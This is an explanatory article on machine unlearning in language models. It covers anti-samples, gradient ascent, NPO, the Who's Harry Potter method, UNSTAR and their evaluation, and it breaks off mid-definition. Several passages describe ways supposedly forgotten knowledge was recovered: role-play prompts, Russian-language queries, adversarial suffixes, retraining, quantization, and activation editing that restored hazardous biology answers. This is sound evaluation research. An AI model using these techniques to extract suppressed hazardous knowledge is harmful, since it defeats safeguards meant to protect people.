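# Anti-sample generation for unlearning in large language models

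## Unlearning and what an anti-sample is

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or at least no longer shows, some chosen piece of knowledge, while keeping the rest of what it learned. Researchers first studied it in classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and more recently in large language models. One approach is to train the model on statements that contradict what it has learned. An anti-sample is a training example made for this purpose. It consists of a question the model can already answer, a false answer, and sometimes an invented reason why the false answer is true. A language model usually writes the anti-samples, and it is often the same model that will be trained on them.

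### Why remove a fact, and why not simply retrain

Language models memorise parts of their training text and can repeat them. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual worries: a model might print someone's social security number, reproduce pages of a Harry Potter novel, or help someone who is stuck making a biological weapon. To protect privacy, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act both let people demand the deletion of their data.

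These motives don't all require the same kind of removal. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removing the influence of particular data, which an author with a copyright claim wants, from removing a capability, which matters more for safety. Someone worried about weapons wants the model to lose the instructions for making them, whatever data it learned them from.

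The obvious way to make a model forget a document is to delete the document from the training data and retrain from scratch. Researchers treat this "exact" unlearning as the gold standard because the new model never saw the text. But retraining a large model is very expensive: Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $500 million on computing in 2024 for the final training runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. Companies won't pay anything close to that each time someone asks to be forgotten. Retraining also requires the complete training data, and *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out that outsiders who want to check a company's work can't get it.

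So in practice people fine-tune the finished model on a small amount of chosen data. They still use the retrained model for comparison, and a benchmark can be designed so that producing it takes little compute. The TOFU benchmark contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune one model on all 200 authors and another on all except those they want forgotten. They then apply an unlearning method to the first model and measure how closely the result resembles the model that was never trained on those authors.

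### The forget set, the retain set and the usual objective

The forget set, $D_f$, contains the questions, answers or texts whose content the model should forget. The retain set, $D_r$, contains those on which the model's behavior should not change. For example, if the forget set contains the question "Where did Harry Potter study?" with the answer "Hogwarts", the retain set might well contain "Who are Harry Potter's best friends?"

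Most methods minimise a sum of two terms. Liu and colleagues gave a version of it in 2024, and *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) still starts from it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for a question and $y$ for its answer. The retain loss $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. The methods differ in their forget loss $\ell_f$. $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the retain set.

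The retain term can take different forms. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, found that ordinary training on harmless questions did not protect the model well, and that penalising any drift from the original model's predictions worked better. They measured this drift with KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Giving the retain loss more weight can improve forgetting, up to a point. When Zhang and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 2 on a TOFU task, forgetting improved along with everything else, but at 5 forgetting got worse again. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves sentence structure while the forget loss removes the particular facts. The model then produces a fluent sentence with the wrong name in it, roughly as a retrained model would.

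### Three families of forget loss

*On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts unlearning methods into suppression, refusal and counterfactual tuning.

Suppression lowers the probability of the original text and names nothing to put in its place. Its simplest form is gradient ascent. Ordinary training moves the weights in small steps that make the training text more probable, and gradient ascent takes the same steps backwards on the forget set. Writing $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to answer $y$, the loss to minimise is

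$$L_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The trouble is that this loss has no floor. As the probability of "Hogwarts" approaches zero its logarithm heads for minus infinity, so training keeps pushing long after the model has stopped saying the word. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's general usefulness soon dropped to zero and its output turned to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), puts a floor under the loss:

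$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_{ref}$ is the model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The gradient of this loss is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{ref}^{\beta}}$$

At the start the two models give the same probabilities and $W$ is 1, so NPO behaves just like gradient ascent. As the model unlearns, $W$ shrinks and the updates weaken. With $\beta = 1$, $W$ is about 0.18 once the probability of "Hogwarts" has fallen to a tenth of its old value, and about 0.02 at a hundredth. For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion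 to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

Refusal training teaches the model to decline. It picks a response $r$, such as "I don't know", and makes it likely:

$$L_{refuse} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(r\mid x)\big]$$

The known risk is that models trained to say "I don't know" about forgotten material will also say it in reply to unrelated questions. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, models that had learned to give this answer about the forgotten authors also gave it to commonsense questions.

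Counterfactual tuning trains the model to give a false substitute $\tilde{y}$, here "Ilvermorny":

$$L_{CF} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y}\mid x)\big]$$

Some versions of counterfactual tuning use whole false passages instead of question-and-answer pairs. The loss is the same as the refusal loss, but with different text. Writing that text is laborious because each fact needs its own plausible falsehood, whereas a single refusal works for every question.

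Yao and colleagues combined gradient ascent with a second term that trained the model to answer forbidden questions with random responses taken from elsewhere. These responses were more irrelevant than false. For example, a question about Harry Potter's school might be answered with the population of China. The extra term still helped preserve the model's quality on ordinary questions, probably because it kept training the model on grammatical sentences.

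### What makes an example an anti-sample

The term "anti-sample" comes from Sinha, Mandal and Kankanhalli (2024), in *UNSTAR*. They reason that training a model takes data samples, a learning method and a loss function, so unlearning might work through the opposite of any of these. Other researchers had already reversed the loss and devised special methods, but few had looked at the data. Sinha and colleagues define a sample as a data point used to train the model, and an anti-sample as one designed to neutralise or reverse the association the model learned from a sample.

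In the running example, the sample pairs the question "Where did Harry Potter study?" with the true answer, Hogwarts. The anti-sample repeats the question, answers "Ilvermorny", and adds that Harry studied there because it was the premier wizarding school in North America, with a diverse magical curriculum and a rich history. Much of the stated reason is true, since Ilvermorny is a North American school in J. K. Rowling's fictional world. Only the link to Harry is false, and the training is meant to change that link.

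Hardly anyone else uses the term "anti-sample". Ye and colleagues call them counterfactual samples, and other researchers call them alternate answers. Some terms are broader. Zhang and colleagues' "uninformed" response, Liu and colleagues' "unlearning response" and Qiu and colleagues' "substitute responses" all include refusals as well as falsehoods. A refusal such as "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it is not an anti-sample in the sense used here.

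Whether training on anti-samples counts as unlearning is debatable. The related field of model editing changes single facts, for instance to update the name of a president. Qiu and colleagues distinguish the two by their goals. Editing aims to teach a specific new fact, while unlearning aims to remove a fact without necessarily replacing it. Liu and colleagues go further, holding that unlearning does not create new answers to old questions. By that test, teaching a model "Ilvermorny" looks much like editing. It still counts as unlearning because the particular replacement doesn't matter, and any other wrong school would have worked.

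### Three choices that separate the methods

The false answer can be written by a person, by the model that will undergo unlearning, or by a separate and perhaps stronger model. It can also be drawn at random from a set of wrong answers. The source matters because a false answer can be too far from the truth or too close to it. When the question was whether Benedetto Varchi was Italian, Sinha and colleagues had to filter out answers such as "No, Varchi was from Italy", which still reveal that he was Italian.

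An anti-sample can give only the false answer, such as "Ilvermorny", or add a rationale, such as the paragraph about the curriculum. Sinha and colleagues include a rationale and have the target model write it. Whether the rationale itself helps is a separate question, because adding one also makes the training example longer and gives the model more false text to learn from.

The remaining choice is whether the model imitates the false answer or learns to prefer it. Imitation is the counterfactual loss above, and "Hogwarts" appears nowhere in it. Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same question and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. In its most common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), the loss is

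$$L_{DPO} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

with $y_w$ the winning answer, $y_l$ the losing one, and $\sigma$ the function that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For Harry Potter, $y_w$ is "Ilvermorny" and $y_l$ is "Hogwarts", so the training pushes directly against the old answer as well as towards the new one. NPO is what remains of this formula after one deletes the term for the winner. The same loss also serves refusal training, with "I don't know" as the winner. Only the gap between the two answers counts, though, so the loss can fall even while "Ilvermorny" itself becomes less likely, provided "Hogwarts" drops faster.

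Many researchers leave the original weights unchanged, whichever loss they use. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model and trains small extra matrices, whose product is added to the frozen weights. This cuts memory use enough that Sinha and colleagues could work on a 7-billion-parameter model with an Apple M3 Pro chip.

### Four meanings of "efficient"

Sinha and colleagues call anti-samples an efficient strategy and say that misleading rationales speed up unlearning. "Efficient" can mean several things here, and a method may be efficient in one sense but not in another.

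Unlearning methods can be compared by how few training steps they need. Gradient ascent is hard to beat by this measure. On the smallest TOFU task, it reached its best forgetting at the sixth step, before its results collapsed. The count also depends on how we decide that unlearning is finished. Yao and colleagues found that the loss on harmful answers had risen sharply after about 200 batches, but despite this apparent success, the model kept giving harmful answers until about batch 1,000.

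It can mean few examples, which is different because a model can train on the same example many times. A method may need fewer anti-samples per fact, or less of the retain data that protects everything else the model has learned. For example, *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that used a ninth of the retain examples and matched or beat methods that used the full retain set.

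Efficiency can mean using little computation, measured in running time or memory. Yao and colleagues reported better results than reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a model on people's judgements, with 2% of its computing time. The total computation for anti-samples has to include generating them. Ye and colleagues stress this extra computation because suppression and refusal training don't need a language model to write their data.

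Finally, it can mean doing little damage relative to the amount forgotten. Ye and colleagues measure this as retain cost, $C_r = \Delta_r/\Delta_f$, the accuracy lost on the retain set divided by the accuracy lost on the forget set. If accuracy falls from 90% to 50% on the forget set and from 90% to 80% on the retain set, the retain cost is 0.25. Retain cost needs to be read alongside the forget score, because a method that barely changes the model can have a very low retain cost.

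### A wrong answer and a missing one

Sinha and colleagues define success only by the model's answer, which must differ from the original answer for questions in the forget set. If the original answer is "Hogwarts", both "Ilvermorny" and a blank line would pass, but neither shows whether the model still holds "Hogwarts" somewhere in its weights.

Cong and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which the unlearned model should give each possible answer to every question the same probability that a model trained only on the retain set would. If that model had never read about Harry Potter, it would presumably spread its guesses over many schools or not recognise the name, and it would have no reason to settle on Ilvermorny. Training on the anti-sample moves the model away from "Hogwarts", but towards an answer that retraining would never have led it to favour.

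If the forget set holds only the novels, while newspaper reviews and fan sites stay in the training data, the retrained model would still output "Hogwarts" fairly often, so removing the word would be a mistake by this standard. Cong and colleagues give a lower bound on the error. If the retrained model gives an answer probability $\rho$, and unlearning lowers it to $\alpha$ or less, then the unlearned and retrained models differ by at least $\rho - \alpha$ in the probability they give to some set of answers. With $\rho$ at 0.30 and $\alpha$ at 0.05, the gap is at least 0.25.

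Yao and colleagues reject the retrained model as the goal for language models and want only that the output move as far as possible from the unwanted answer. That seems reasonable for weapons recipes, where it doesn't matter whether the model resembles a retrained one. But they would rather a model gave no answer than an incorrect one. Liu and colleagues similarly worry that invented replacements blur the line between unlearning and hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods as fact.

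If the goal is only to keep the old answer from coming out, an unlearning method should be judged by how easily someone can recover that answer. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which supposedly forgotten material returned after cleverly worded prompts or a little retraining. In one case, copyrighted text returned after quantization alone, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. Unlearning with LoRA is even easier to reverse. Qiu and colleagues note that with added modules in general, anyone who can switch off the added part recovers the original model, which still answers "Hogwarts".

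## Generic words in place of names in "Who's Harry Potter"

Researchers trained image classifiers on wrong answers well before anyone tried it on language models. A classifier has a fixed list of labels, so a false answer is easy to produce. *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (2020) gives the sensitive pictures random wrong labels and trains the network a little longer. *Random Relabeling for Efficient Machine Unlearning* (2023) adds one copy of the picture for each wrong label. *Robust Machine Unlearning for Quantized Neural Networks via Adaptive Gradient Reweighting* (2025) warns that a label far from the true one, such as "car" for a cat, may shift the weights so much that the network forgets things it should keep. It proposes using the wrong label closest to the true one.

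A random label leaves the picture alone and falsifies the label. Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning*, kept the label and falsified the picture. They wanted a classifier to forget a whole class without using any pictures from it, since the company might already have had to delete them. They froze the trained network and adjusted an image of random noise to make the network's error as large as possible:

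$$\arg\min_{N}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-L(f,y)+\lambda\,\lVert w_{noise}\rVert\big]$$

Here $N$ is the noise, $y$ is the class to forget, $L$ is the loss of the network $f$ for that class, and the last term keeps the pixel values $w_{noise}$ small. They then trained the network to label this noise as the class to forget, for example an airplane, which overwrote what it had learned about airplanes. A last round of training on pictures from the other classes repaired some of the damage. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one network's accuracy fell from 81% to 0 on the forgotten class and from 78% to 71% on the rest. Dividing the 6.8-point drop on the rest by the 81-point drop on the forgotten class gives a retain cost of about 0.08. The procedure took less than four seconds, against about ten minutes for retraining.

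Yash Sinha and colleagues' UNSTAR brought the word "anti-sample" to language models, but the 2023 revision of Tarun and colleagues' paper had already described the noise as "anti-samples for a given class". Murari Mandal and Mohan Kankanhalli co-wrote both papers.

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, so every token in a book is, in a sense, the label for the text before it. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) replaced those labels throughout the Harry Potter books.

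### Guessing what a model without the books would predict

Eldan and Russinovich, both at Microsoft, worked mainly on Llama-2-7b-chat, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. They first considered gradient ascent and gave two reasons against it. First, if Harry says "Hello. My name is Harry" in the book, making the last word less likely would mostly damage what the model has learned about the phrase "my name is". Second, if the text reads "Harry Potter's two best friends are", making "Ron" less likely just makes "Hermione" more likely.

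"Who's Harry Potter" aims to replace each token with the one that a model not trained on the Harry Potter books would have predicted, called the generic prediction. No such model was available, so the paper estimates its predictions in two ways and combines them.

The first estimate came from making the problem worse. They trained a copy of Llama-2 further on the books, along with synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them, about 3.1 million tokens in all. This "reinforced" model saw Harry Potter everywhere. Given only "His best friends were", with no mention of wizards, it went on to name Ron and Hermione. Any token that became more likely through the extra training was therefore probably specific to the books, and they penalised it:

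$$v_{generic} = v_{baseline} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_{reinforced} - v_{baseline}\big)$$

Each $v$ is a list of logits, one for every token in the model's vocabulary. Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a token that became less likely keeps its old score. "Who's Harry Potter" sets $\alpha$ to 5.

The formula goes wrong in two situations. First, if a sentence describes Harry going to find somebody, the original model might rank Ron first and Hermione second, while the reinforced model ranks them the other way round. The formula then penalises Hermione and leaves Ron on top. Second, after a prompt full of famous names, the original model is already nearly certain of the continuation, so further training hardly changes its predictions and there is almost nothing to subtract.

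For its second estimate, "Who's Harry Potter" used GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, to list the distinctive expressions in passages of the books, with a generic substitute for each. The resulting dictionary had about 1,500 entries. It replaced "Hogwarts" with "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" with "Skyball", "Slytherin" with "Serpent House" and "Harry" with "Jon". The original model then predicted each next token of the text translated with this dictionary.

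They then fine-tuned the model to make those predictions while reading the *untranslated* text. If they had only renamed Harry inside the model, a user could have swapped the names in a question and swapped them back in the answer. They wanted to break the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic", so "Harry Potter" had to stay in the text while the prediction that followed it changed.

Training on labels with generic names made the model inconsistent. In the sentence "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", the first "Harry" stays in the input, but the label for the second would be "Jon". Eldan and Russinovich reduced the problem by leaving repeated names out of the loss and lowering the scores of substitutes for names that had already appeared.

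### One sentence through the procedure

If the dictionary turns "Harry Potter studies" into "Jon studies", the original model receives "Jon studies" and the reinforced model receives "Harry Potter studies". The probabilities below are invented for illustration. They assume that the surrounding paragraph mentions cauldrons and spells, which the dictionary doesn't replace, so "magic" is still the most likely word after "Jon studies".

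| Next token | Original model, "Jon studies" | Reinforced model, "Harry Potter studies" | Relative score after the subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| magic | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.009 |
| law | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| art | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Logits behave like logarithms of probabilities, so subtracting five times the rise in a logit means dividing the probability by its growth factor five times. "Magic" doubled, so its score falls to $0.30/2^5$, or about 0.009. "Law" and "art" became less likely, so the ReLU term is zero and their scores don't change. "Law" now has the highest score and becomes the label. The training example is the original text, "Harry Potter studies", with "law" as the token to predict. Every position in the books gets a label this way, and the model trains on the result for roughly 150 steps.

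In the real experiment, the probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" started at 0.22, fell to 0.016 after 100 steps and reached zero after 120. The probability of "law" never rose above about 0.04. The probability of "the" rose the most, from 0.09 to 0.57. Many of the labels were similarly ordinary words. In a passage where the characters "directed their wands" into corners, the label for "wands" was "gaze".

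### What the 2023 experiment measured

The original training of Llama-2-7b took more than 184,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Eldan and Russinovich put their fine-tuning at a tiny fraction of that, about one GPU-hour in the abstract and two in the introduction (half an hour on four A100 chips). Both figures seem to cover only the last stage, though. Training the reinforced model took three passes over the same 3.1 million tokens, compared with two for the final fine-tuning, and GPT-4 also had to process the passages and generate the dictionary.

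Eldan and Russinovich measured forgetting with a "familiarity" score. GPT-4 wrote 300 prompts based on passages from the books, such as a sentence about a boy's scar that breaks off before "forehead". It then graded the model's completions, giving full credit for details unique to Harry Potter and a fifth of that for general wizardry that the prompt had not suggested. They found GPT-4 inaccurate as a grader and checked the final model's completions by hand. A second version of the score used 30 prompts and added up the probability the model gave to tokens specific to the books.

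| | Before | 20 steps | 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (completions) | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.007 |
| Familiarity (probabilities) | 0.244 | 0.062 | 0.006 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 0.440 | 0.431 | 0.414 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.577 | 0.569 | 0.557 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.807 | 0.802 | 0.796 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 0.663 | 0.676 | 0.657 |

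Most of the drop in familiarity came in the first 20 steps. By the end, the ARC-Challenge score had fallen 2.6 points, the largest loss on any of the seven benchmarks. "Who's Harry Potter" achieved this without a retain set, probably because so many of the labels are ordinary English that training on the forget set also helps preserve the model's general abilities.

Both estimates were necessary. With the reinforced model alone, familiarity fell only modestly, and the method failed on prompts as basic as "Harry Potter's best friends are". The dictionary alone could lower familiarity as much as the two combined, but benchmark scores fell further, to 0.54 on HellaSwag and 0.40 on ARC-Challenge.

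When asked who Harry Potter is, the fine-tuned model described "a British actor, writer, and director". In other completions, Harry's two best friends were a talking cat and a dragon, Ron and Hermione went to the park to play basketball, and Snape came from the television comedy *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air*. Some of the original knowledge remained. The model still gave "Mudblood" as the wizards' insult for people with non-magical parents, and its list of fictional schools began with a "Hogwarts School for Magic" from a series about a character called Harry Hex.

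Nobody had written these falsehoods into the training data. The model had lost its usual continuation and produced false answers in its place, which varied. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) reports it answering that J. K. Rowling did not write the Harry Potter series, that no such series exists, and that *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* is a mystery novel by Chris Moriarty.

### Averaging over many substitute names

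Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, asked why swapping names should work at all. (They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues of the previous section.) Their answer uses causal inference, the study of how to separate cause from mere correlation. Their example is Wilhelm Wattenbach, a German historian born in the town of Rantzau. The facts of his life, $E$, influence both the opening of a sentence about him, $X$, and the way it continues, $Y$. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. A model that knew nothing about Wattenbach could rely only on what the opening itself implies, for instance that "was born in the town of" calls for the name of a town. The standard way to isolate that direct influence is to average over all the lives he might have had:

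$$p(Y\mid do(X=x)) = \sum_e p(Y\mid X=x, E=e)\,p(E=e)$$

The notation $do(X=x)$ means that we set the opening to $x$ ourselves, so it gives no information about which life $e$ is the real one. The language model has learned only about the life Wattenbach actually led, so Liu and colleagues used other people's lives. They replaced his name with another, such as Paul Marston, and told the model to complete a passage about Paul Marston. They then moved any probability the model gave to Marston's name back to Wattenbach's. They did this with 20 names that GPT-4 had made up, averaged the predictions, and trained the model to match the average on Wattenbach's own Wikipedia page. On this view, the 2023 dictionary is a special case that uses one substitute name and doesn't change it back.

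Both differences matter. Without the last renaming, the model answers about the stand-in instead. After training with Donald Trump as the stand-in for the French actress Dany Robin, it gave Trump's birth name when asked for Robin's. Averaging makes the model more likely to say it doesn't know. If the model confidently gave a different birthplace for each of 20 names, each town would get only 5% in the average, and no single false answer would stand out. Because the model knows little about any of the names, "I don't know" is a likely answer for all of them and comes out highest in the average. Asked about Benedetto Varchi, a Renaissance humanist, historian and poet, the model trained with a single substitute name invented a Swiss-Italian physician, while the model trained with 20 apologised and said it could find nobody of that name. Liu and colleagues report that the 20-name model gave this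 kind of response to over 90% of questions about forgotten people.

Adding more false biographies moved the method away from counterfactual tuning and towards refusal, although no training document contained a refusal. Whether that is an improvement depends on the goal. On the TOFU benchmark of invented authors, the single-name version was closer to a model that had never seen the forgotten authors, because such a model also tends to give specific wrong answers.

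In a variation, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on fictitious biographies that GPT-4 had written about the people to forget. The model forgot nearly as well, so the company doing the unlearning wouldn't need a document with the person's real details. The biographies are close to anti-samples, but the model still learned the averaged predictions at each position instead of learning to repeat the text.

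To test this, Liu and colleagues built the Wikipedia Person Unlearn (WPU) dataset. Earlier tests either did not distinguish what a model should forget in a document from what it should keep, or used invented people who appeared only in the model's fine-tuning data. Liu and colleagues took real people from Wikidata, a public database, and left out anyone whose Wikipedia page had 2,000 or more views a month, because facts about famous people are spread over too many documents. GPT-4 wrote up to 20 questions and answers from each page. The researchers kept only the questions that Llama-2-7b-chat could answer without being given the page, and only the people with at least four such questions. That left 100 people and 476 questions for the forget set.

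Of the retain questions, 1,826 are about other things that the person's page links to, such as the town of Rantzau, and 493 are about celebrities. The questions about linked pages are the harder test, since a method that damages the model's knowledge of everything in Wattenbach's biography will fail them. The UNSTAR experiments later used the same data.

Liu and colleagues' method beat the 2023 method on these questions, but the comparison isn't quite fair. They could not get the original code, so they wrote their own version of the 2023 method, with the name change and without the reinforced model. On a 100-point scale for hiding the true answers about two people the models were meant to forget, this version scored 76 and Liu and colleagues' method scored 86. When they attacked the models by adding optimised nonsense to the input, the scores were 75 and 76, so the lead shrank from ten points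 to one.

### What was still in the Harry Potter model

Eldan and Russinovich suspected that their own tests were not demanding enough, so they published the model and invited others to look for flaws in its unlearning. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) did so in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. They measured the model's familiarity with Harry Potter at 77% below that of the original Llama-2, a large drop, though smaller than the 98% implied by the 2023 figures. The model also did better than the simpler alternative of telling Llama-2 to pretend that it had never heard of Harry Potter.

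They then tried to get the knowledge back. One prompt explained that the user's grandmother used to read the books aloud and that the details were fading. This prompt and a summary of the plot each raised familiarity modestly. Further training on 8,000 sentences from the first three books brought the model close to the original Llama-2. That alone doesn't prove that the knowledge had survived, because the model could have learned it from those sentences. The results from translated prompts are also hard to interpret. The unlearned model stayed below the original in Spanish and Russian, but the original did badly in those languages too. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) got a supposedly unlearned model to explain who Harry Potter, Dumbledore and Snape are by asking in Russian.

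The trivia results are much more damaging. Lynch and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1,239 questions about the books. The unlearned model did almost as well as the original Llama-2 when choosing between two answers, and slightly better when writing short answers. They suggest that the familiarity score overstates how well this kind of unlearning works. To score highly, a model has to produce words like "Hogwarts" unprompted, which the training taught it to avoid, whereas a multiple-choice question only requires it to pick a letter.

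They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from a model's internal activity. The probes did as well on the unlearned model as on the original for easy questions, with a small gap for hard ones. The unlearned model had learned not to write certain words in certain places, but it retained most of its information about the plot.

The training also damaged related knowledge that it should have preserved. Lynch and colleagues tested five neighbouring subjects and found that the model's familiarity fell in four, including English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films. The general benchmarks used in 2023 had not revealed this because they contained no questions on subjects so close to the books.

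These results concern a 2023 method on a model that is now several generations old. Researchers still use the method as a test case. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) applied it to models up to Llama 3.1 8B, then attacked them with automatically generated prompts. The general problem has also persisted. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites Lucki and colleagues' finding that existing methods mostly obscure knowledge rather than remove it. In one of their tests, editing a model's internal activity without changing its weights raised its score on hazardous biology questions to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

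### No false claim and no reason

In the abstract of the journal version of UNSTAR, Sinha and colleagues call Eldan and Russinovich's substitutes "token based" anti-samples. The description fits because each label contradicts the book for only one token. At the next position, the model's input is still the real text, including "Hogwarts" and "Ron", and it gets another unrelated label. The labels don't form a sentence when put in a row, and the training data contains no complete statement that Harry Potter studied law or went to any school other than Hogwarts.

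The method can target only what a dictionary can rename. Eldan and Russinovich doubted that it would carry over to non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive terms and more abstract ideas. A list of names also offers no obvious way to make the model forget where Harry went to school but remember his friends and his scar. A question paired with one false answer targets that fact directly. The pair can also include a reason to believe the false answer, which can't fit in a next-token label.

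## How UnSTAR writes false answers and rationales

Sinha and colleagues generated reasons for UnSTAR's false answers by reversing part of the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a technique for improving a model's reasoning.

### The Self-Taught Reasoner

Language models often do better on hard questions if they write out their reasoning before answering. In 2022, training a model to do this took a large collection of worked solutions, which were expensive to have people write. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had the model write its own rationales. This required many questions with known answers, but only about ten worked examples to show the model what a rationale looks like.

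The model writes a rationale and then an answer for every question. If the answer is right, the rationale goes into a training set. Zelikman and colleagues fine-tune the model on this set, run the improved model on all the questions again, and repeat until the results level off. Each round of training starts from the original model to avoid overfitting.

So far the model learns nothing from the questions it gets wrong, so it stops improving once it has solved all the questions it can. Zelikman and colleagues address this with rationalization, in which they put the right answer into the prompt as a hint and ask the model to write reasoning that leads there. One of their examples asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct. The model then only has to explain why groceries would be in a cart at that moment. If the new rationale ends in the right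 answer, they add it to the training set without the hint, so the model trains on it as though it had worked out the answer unaided.

They tried this on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options per question, GPT-J scored 60.0% after training on the answers alone. Training on its own successful rationales raised this to 68.8%, and adding rationalization raised it to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% scored by GPT-3, which is thirty times larger. Rationalization also helped with addition, raising accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32% in a single round. It made little difference on school-level word problems (10.7% with it, 10.1% without).

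Bad reasoning can get through because the filter checks only the final answer. Zelikman and colleagues found rationales that stayed on topic without arguing for anything, and others that just asserted that the answer fitted the question. They warn that the problem is worst where guessing often succeeds, as with yes-or-no questions.

### Asking for reasons when the answer is right

In STaR, the model gets a hint when its answer is wrong. In UnSTAR, it gets one when its answer is right, and the hint is false. For the forget set, the procedure is:

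1. Pick a question and its true answer.
2. Have the original model write several paraphrases of the question, with a false answer for each. These pairs form a question bank.
3. Take a paraphrase from the bank and put it to the current model.
4. If the model's answer differs from the true one, count that paraphrase as unlearned and remove it from the bank.
5. If the model still gives the true answer, show it the false answer and have it write a justification. Fine-tune it on the paraphrase, the false answer and the justification together, then go back to step 3.

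The model also writes harder paraphrases as the process goes on, to find wordings that still bring out the old answer. Sinha and colleagues say in one place that the harder questions come after the model has unlearned the easier ones, and in another that they come when the first paraphrases have failed to make it forget.

For the retain set, UnSTAR runs similar steps with true answers. If the model stops naming Ron and Hermione as Harry Potter's best friends, UnSTAR trains it on the correct answer until it names them again. In the pseudocode, this happens after all the forgetting, and no later step returns to the forget set, so the procedure would not detect it if retain training brought back the forgotten answer "Hogwarts".

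This design saves work because the model writes and trains on justifications only for wordings that still produce the true answer. If the first few examples change its answer to every paraphrase, the model only needs to answer each remaining question in the bank once.

UnSTAR keeps less of STaR than its name suggests. STaR trains mostly on rationales that the model wrote without hints. Only about a tenth of the questions used to train its final CommonsenseQA model had hinted rationales. UnSTAR's forget training uses only hinted text. It also keeps training the same model instead of restarting from the original, so any damage from one round carries over into the next.

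STaR also discards a hinted rationale that fails to reach the hinted answer. The UnSTAR loop has no such check, though one would have been useful. Sinha and colleagues print five examples for the question about Harry's school, and in four of them the justification names a different school from the false answer. One pairs the answer "Spellbound Institute" with a justification that puts Harry at the "Enchanted Academy".

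Even the matching example contains no reason. Its justification for "Mystic School" is "Harry Potter enrolls for his education in magic at Mystic School", which just repeats the claim. This matters because Sinha and colleagues presented unlearning through anti-samples as a new idea in the 2024 preprint, but in the 2025 journal version they claim novelty only for "reasoning-based" anti-samples. Their Ilvermorny example does contain a reason of sorts, since it mentions the school's standing and curriculum, but the five printed justifications are closer to the empty rationales that Zelikman and colleagues complained about.

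### Filtering the questions and the answers

Some of the model's paraphrases and false answers are unusable. A paraphrase can shift from Harry's schooling to Hermione's achievements, and a supposedly false answer can be true. Sinha and colleagues screen both with the same two similarity measures, keeping paraphrases that are close to the original question and false answers that are far from the true one.

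The first measure is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. It measures differences in spelling, so texts with a small edit distance can still differ in meaning. Turning "Where did Harry Potter study?" into "What did Harry Potter study?" takes three edits, but the answer changes from a school to a subject.

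The other measure uses sentence embeddings. A small neural network converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and its training gives sentences with similar meanings similar lists. For two lists $u$ and $v$, the cosine similarity is

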